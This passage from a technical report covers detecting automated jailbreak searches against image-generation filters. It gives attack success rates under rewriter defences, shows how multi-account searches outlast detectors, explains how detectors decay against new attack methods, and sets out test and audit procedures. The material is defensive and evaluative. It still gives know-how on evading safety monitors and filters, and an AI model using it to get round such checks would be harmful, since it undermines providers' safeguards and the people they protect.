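so it keeps only 1% of the repeated part. Without this step, attacks on the model Llama 3 succeeded 10.9 percentage points more often, a larger effect than removing any other component had.

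The following results are for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with another model judging which attacks succeeded:

| Attack | No defence | Fixed rewriter | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, an evolutionary search | 67% | 40% | 23% |
| PAIR, which revises a prompt up to 20 times | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| TAP, which tries up to 40 prompts | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| LLMStinger, which trains an attacking model | 73% | 47% | 33% |

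Continued learning cut the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed rewriter did, but it did slightly worse than the fixed rewriter on harmless prompts. Kaneko and colleagues measured performance on these prompts by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a good reference answer better. Perplexity was 6.8 without a defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with continued learning. It doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the model wrongly refused, which is the figure a provider would need most.

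The method could fit into an image service fairly easily, because some services already rewrite prompts. Villa and colleagues found that the rewriting step in DALL·E 3 softened harmful requests. But the results would probably be weaker than those in the table, for several reasons.

The test mixed about 2,000 harmful tasks with 4,000 harmless ones, but searches would make up a far smaller share of requests on an image service. If all customers shared one rewriter, the few refusals from a search would have almost no influence on it. A separate rewriter for each suspicious account or prompt family would learn faster but cost more to run, and Kaneko and colleagues already name computing cost as a limitation.

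The method also treats every refusal as correct. If the filter wrongly refused the aerobics show, the rewriter would learn to make similar prompts fail more reliably. A provider could train it only on refusals that a second check had confirmed. It would still learn slowly from a search for political images, because such a search produces few refusals.

Finally, the experiment used existing attacks, none of which were designed for a defence that changes while they run. Kaneko and colleagues say it is uncertain how well the method would work against new techniques.

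### Testers whose traffic looks like an attack

Researchers who test a provider's filters send much the same requests as attackers, so a good detector will flag them too. Detectors can also flag tests unrelated to safety. In Vidibor (2025), *AzureOpenAI Error*, a customer lost access to Azure's OpenAI service during load testing, which checks how a system copes with heavy traffic. A Microsoft moderator replied that the monitoring system evaluates traffic patterns, prompts and volume, and may block an account even when its use is legitimate.

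The UK's AI Security Institute avoided this problem by running its search on accounts that were exempt from bans. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the institute reported its findings to the companies at least six weeks before publication and withheld the code, the attack texts and some details of the method. Both companies reproduced the attack. Few outside researchers have a government institute's access. Villa and colleagues worked as regular users within the rate limits and reported a vulnerability in the DALL·E 3 interface to OpenAI, which acknowledged it three days later.

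A dispute at Midjourney shows what can happen without an agreement. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the generator could produce pictures very close to scenes from well-known films. The Decoder reports that, by Southen's account, the company deleted images from his account, banned him and removed him from its Discord group. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes that Midjourney retaliated the same day. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) reports that the company also changed its terms so that trying to violate intellectual property rights could lead to legal action or a permanent ban. Those terms could easily cover a tester who deliberately checks for copied images.

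The case concerned copyright, and Southen says the company acted because of his public comments, so it isn't evidence that a detector mistook him for an attacker. But it shows why researchers want protection in advance. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour under which AI companies would protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions and legal action.

OpenAI has a narrower programme for biology, called Trusted Access, to which eligible researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply. It is unclear whether any provider has an equivalent for testing image filters. An exemption for such testing could specify the accounts, dates, kinds of images and number of calls it covers. It should protect testers from suspension, but the provider should still log their calls, because otherwise someone who stole a tester's login could run a search unnoticed.

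### Appeals

A provider that acts on statistical evidence will sometimes be wrong, so it needs a way to reverse its decisions. Google says its suspension and closure notices to customers include a link for appeals. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks someone's harmless requests, it asks them to send its support staff the exact message, the time and, if available, the request number. Rating a single answer as bad doesn't immediately lift checks on the account.

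When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's safety identifier from GPT-5, and it currently can't reverse the block. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer follows this advice, a mistaken block becomes permanent.

Customers report mixed experiences with appeals. In a thread started by Eduzone, *Access to Google Cloud Platform has been restricted. why?*, another user says they appealed twice and got no response. In *Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports being suspended without being told which rule they had broken, then losing their appeal. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to post, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often appeals work.

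Attackers can appeal too, and a detailed reply would show them what triggered the detector. Reviewers can avoid this by asking the customer for evidence without disclosing their own. A design studio can show the catalogue it made 4,000 pictures for, while someone running a search would struggle to explain why they needed hundreds of versions of the same scene.

Reviewing appeals is manageable if false alarms are rare enough. In the earlier example, clustered refusals caused about 250 false alarms among 100,000 new customers in a week. If all 250 appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 63 hours, which would require two full-time reviewers. They would also need to work quickly, because a provider that deletes prompts after 55 days may have nothing left to check if an appeal takes two months.

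## Testing the detector and choosing its threshold

The 250 weekly false alarms in that example are based on assumed refusal rates, so a real provider would have to measure its own rates. The provider also has to set a threshold for how much evidence the detector needs before it flags an account. A lower threshold catches searches earlier but flags more customers, a trade-off that Hooda and colleagues measured on image classifiers. The right threshold depends on how common searches are and what happens to a flagged account.

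### What to measure

Four figures cover most of what a provider needs to know:

- **Requests until detection**: the target calls a search makes before the provider acts on the alarm.
- **Prohibited images obtained before detection**.
- **Cost in accounts**: the accounts an attacker must spend to finish the search.
- **Ordinary accounts flagged per day**.

An average request count can hide the searches a detector misses, so a provider should report those separately. Suppose a detector stops 90 of 100 test searches after 13 requests each and misses the other ten, which run for all 4,000 requests. The average is 13 requests for the searches it caught, but about 412 for all 100.

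The number of prohibited images varies a lot between runs because successes are rare. Someone with finished RISE strategies succeeds about once in 90 calls on GPT-Image-2, so a detector that acts after 100 calls would let through about one success on average. Some runs would produce none and others three. Even 20 runs would produce only about 22 successes in total, give or take five.

If a detector must collect k new queries before each detection, an attack of Q queries can trigger at most Q/(k+1) detections, rounded down, according to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022). This limits how many accounts the attacker needs. The detector that Chen and colleagues built already reached this limit against the Boundary Attack, so only a design that needed fewer queries per detection could have forced the attacker to use more accounts.

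### Why accuracy per request misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, barely distinguishes a useless detector from an excellent one when search requests are rare. Suppose a service makes 4 billion images in a week and 1,000 searches account for 4 million of them. A detector that never flags anything classifies 99.9% of requests correctly. One that finds half of the search requests with no false positives scores 99.95%, which is only 0.05 percentage points higher.

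Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found the same problem in tests of malware detectors. They combined harmless apps from Google's app store first with malware from Chinese app stores, then with malware from Google's own. One detector's accuracy barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. A detector for prompt searches could similarly learn to recognise the red team's office network if every recorded search came from there.

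The share of search requests that a detector flags can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged only 2% of the Boundary Attack's queries. Li and colleagues, who built Blacklight, criticise it for this because a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Even at that 2% rate, the attacker loses 288 accounts if the provider closes the account at each detection, but 98% of the queries get through if the provider only rejects the flagged ones.

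### How many flagged accounts are running searches

The following example is illustrative, since nobody has published the number of accounts that run prompt searches. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million accounts do, and the detector catches 99% of them. The share of flagged accounts that are running searches is then

share = (1,000 × 0.99) / (1,000 × 0.99 + ordinary accounts × false-positive rate)

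| False-positive rate | Searches flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share that are searches | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 100,000 | 1% | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 9% | 2,700 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 990 | 100 | 91% | 270 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, 99 out of every 100 flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers. Automatic bans would be indefensible at that rate, and human review would take a dozen people about a year. At 1 in 100,000, the same dozen people could finish in about a week, but automatic bans would still affect more ordinary customers than attackers.

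Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. Catching every search would add only ten to the 990 already caught, whereas halving the false-positive rate from 1 in 100,000 would prevent 500 customers from being wrongly flagged. A stricter threshold would also miss more searches. But even if reducing the false-positive rate to 1 in a million cut detection to 60%, 86% of flagged accounts would be running searches. A provider could therefore use two thresholds, a strict one for automatic suspension and a looser one for review or slower service.

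A second check makes a flagged account more likely to be a real search if it uses different evidence. Suppose it confirms 90% of the searches that the first detector flagged but only 1% of the ordinary accounts. At a first-stage false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 891 searches and ten ordinary accounts would remain. The real result would be worse, because ordinary accounts that trigger one check often trigger the other. A horror film studio, for example, may have both many refusals and a large family of related prompts.

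The share of flagged accounts that are actually running searches also depends on how many accounts run them, which is unknown. If only 100 do, the share at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 falls from 50% to 9%. A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. If it applies to each account each day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts every day.

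The base-rate fallacy here is the mistake of overlooking how rare attacks are. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described its importance for detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the fallacy still affects the field and recommends studying false positives as closely as successful detections. For an image service, this could reveal, for example, that half of the false positives come from one badly designed application.

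*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the fallacy in practice. The researchers checked their detector of malicious computer commands for false positives and found far more than they had expected. They would still rather have analysts sort through false alarms than tighten the detector and miss attacks. That is reasonable when analysts are reading computer commands, but on an image service each false alarm may mean that a stranger reads a customer's private prompts, so the case for a strict threshold is stronger.

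### A test procedure

Reviewing flagged accounts shows how many flags are wrong, but it doesn't show how many searches the detector missed. Checking random accounts wouldn't help much either. If one account in 100,000 runs a search, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The provider has to add searches of its own:

1. **Record red-team searches.** Testers run several known search methods against the service and keep every prompt, answer and time. They use subjects for which they can lawfully make pictures.
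2. **Replay them inside real traffic.** The provider inserts the recordings into past traffic on one account, on many accounts, and among an application's ordinary requests. The detector runs on the provider's systems, and testers receive totals, not customers' prompts.
3. **Hold out whole search methods.** The team sets the threshold with some methods and tests it on others. Splitting the prompts of one method between the two groups would show only that the detector recognises what it has already seen.
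4. **Include difficult customers.** The test covers designers, batch customers and applications with many users behind one key, and reports false positives for each group.
5. **Freeze the threshold, then test on later weeks.** The team writes down beforehand what result would count as a pass.
6. **Let an independent team adapt to the detector.**
7. **Repeat after each change to a filter or image model.**

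After the first alarm, a replay no longer shows what a real search would do. The provider would start treating the account differently, so a real search would receive different answers and send different prompts, while the recorded ones stay the same. Testers also have to run the searches again for a new filter, because the recordings contain the old filter's refusals.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, shows why several of these steps matter. The study covers attackers who use many accounts to collect a language model's answers and train a copy. Khilar inserted such campaigns into real chat traffic and compared each period with and without the campaign, counting an alarm as a detection only if it disappeared when the campaign was removed.

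Thresholds went out of date quickly. Khilar set them to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, but thresholds fixed in the early weeks raised one in 12% of later weeks. Resetting them from the preceding eight weeks lowered one detector's false alarm rate to 0.7%, while the others stayed between 2.9% and 14.2%. With constant resetting, however, a campaign that grows slowly during those eight weeks becomes part of the detector's baseline for normal activity.

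Ordinary customers also caused alarms. When groups of accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, the detector fired in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying campaigns. An image provider might get similar false alarms from a company that compares services by sending each one the same thousand prompts.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate among such customers. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to design studios and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. Those 500 false positives amount to only 1 in 200,000 of all accounts.

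Searches also have to be about as rare in the test as they are on the real service. In Khilar's tests, attackers usually controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms at the intended level and caught many campaigns.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in n independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 independent ordinary accounts with no false alarms. Khilar had no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would put the rate below 0.3% if the windows were independent, but they came from only 24 weeks. Counting weeks instead, as Khilar does, gives a limit of about 12%. Image generator accounts sampled from the same week may not be independent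 either, because they may all be requesting characters from the same new film.

Mistakes in such tests are common even among experts. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of their ten listed pitfalls in every one. In 73% of the papers, the detector had at least partly benefited from information it wouldn't have had in real use, such as data from the future. Khilar guarded against this by freezing the system before evaluating it once on data from 17 later weeks, and by recording predictions before each experiment. Of the 184 predictions, 74 were wrong.

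### A red team that adapts

Designers tend to test a detector against the attacks they had in mind. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a sequential monitor of chatbot conversations caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of clean conversations.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who build the defences, so that the two don't share blind spots. Because a determined attacker may put in much more effort than the red team, the red team should get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds. For a prompt-search detector, full knowledge seems the better choice, because a looser threshold makes the measured number of requests until detection hard to interpret.

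Account bans complicate the test because testers who keep losing accounts spend their time replacing them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests evaluating an AI assistant's account bans separately. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, adds a time penalty and lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time determines the penalty.

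The result is a curve for each tester that relates time spent on evasion to the number of harmful requests the service fulfilled. An image provider could draw the same curve for prohibited images, using the number of accounts instead of time. If the detector stops a search after 13 requests and the team needs 40 accounts for its first success, the curve shows this directly, unlike a single detection rate.

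Clymer and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, with a red team that watches social media and black markets for new methods. The developer in their proposal promises to respond before the risk exceeds a set limit. Their placeholder response time of one month would be far too long for an image service on which a full RISE run can take a few hours.

### How detectors decay

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector of text jailbreaks becomes outdated, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests to language models from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

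They then retrained it every week, using its own decisions about the past week as labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version caught over the whole period while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests:

| Training | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with correct labels for every request | 99.7% |

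Retraining thus recovered nearly all the loss without further human labelling, but it depended on the first human-labelled set. When that set covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly, while versions trained on correct labels stayed at 99.8%.

Self-training works only while attacks change gradually. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that weren't in the data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN, an evolutionary search, and 14% of those from GCG. The best argument for holding out whole search methods is that a detector that scores 99.7% on familiar attacks can miss most prompts from a new one.

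A second system did better on the new attacks. It takes a prompt that received a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the request, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt. It caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts. An image provider might be able to test a suspicious way of writing on other scenes in a similar way, since RISE's strategies often work for more than one scene.

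These results don't show how quickly a search detector would lose accuracy. Piet and colleagues' detector classifies single prompts rather than account histories, and its training data contained jailbreaks written by people. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector, and jailbreaks made up about a sixth of their data, far more than in real traffic. Self-training could be riskier for account histories, because a search the detector misses would enter the next training set labelled as ordinary use.

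### How the image judge changes the result

Counting the prohibited images obtained before detection requires some way to identify them other than the provider's filter, which passed them all. Most research uses an automated judge, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the common ones are unreliable.

They compared several judges with human labels on about 1,300 pictures. For the 64 pictures in the nudity set from GPT-Image-2, 21 of them explicit, the published error rates imply these counts:

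| Judge | Pictures flagged | Flagged pictures that people called explicit |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 7 | 5 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 19 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with criteria adjusted to human labels | 22 | 15 |
| InternVL2 | About 60 | 20 |

The same search would seem to have produced 7 prohibited images or 60, depending on the judge. CLIP-NSFW comes close to the right total, but only because its 7 false alarms nearly make up for the 9 explicit pictures it missed. NudeNet did even worse on two other services. It found 8% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3 and 5% of those from Nano Banana 2. (The text of the paper gives a range of 4% to 8% for well-defended services, which doesn't match the 24% in its own table for GPT-Image-2.)

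The judge's threshold matters nearly as much. Gemini scores each picture from 0 to 1. On a set of 582 pictures, 216 of them explicit, it would count about 350 violations at a threshold of 0.5, 260 at 0.7 and 89 at 0.8. Other judges refuse to score some pictures. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582, and a test that ignored refusals would miss many of the images it was supposed to count.

If a person has checked a sample, the provider can correct the total:

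estimated violations = flagged pictures × precision / recall

Precision is again the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of prohibited pictures that the judge flags. Multiplying the judge's figure by precision and dividing by recall corrects for its errors. For Gemini in the table, this gives 22 × 0.68 / 0.71, or about 21. The sample used to measure precision and recall should come from the same test, because precision falls when prohibited pictures are rarer.

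A search guided by a faulty judge is also a poor test of a detector. In a run of RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, but the adjusted judge found only three violating pictures in 990 calls. A provider that tested its detector with such a run would conclude that almost no prohibited images got through, when the search had been steered toward pictures that NudeNet wrongly counted as violations.

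People are the best available judges, although they disagree too. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 for hateful images. Human labelling is practical if the detector works quickly, because a search stopped after 100 single-image calls leaves at most 100 pictures to check.

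### What an outside assessor should ask

A provider may reasonably keep its thresholds secret, since they would tell an attacker how far a search can go. An assessor can still ask for:

- the number of ordinary accounts flagged per day, how the provider established that they were ordinary, and how many lost access before anyone reviewed them;
- the requests each test search made before the provider acted, including searches it never caught;
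- the number of prohibited images obtained by category, with the judge, its threshold and its agreement with people;
- the cost in accounts, and how the provider estimated the difficulty of opening a new one;
- separate false-positive figures for designers, batch customers and applications with many users;
- the search methods held out of development, and how rare searches were in the test;
- the dates of the traffic used for setting the threshold and for testing it;
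- who tried to evade the detector, how long they had and what they knew;
- the date of the last full test, and every filter or model change since;
- the share of requests the detector doesn't examine, for example because the customer's contract forbids it.

The last item can matter more than all the others. If the detector catches 99% of searches on the accounts it examines, but a tenth of all searches run on other accounts, the provider catches at most about 89% of searches.
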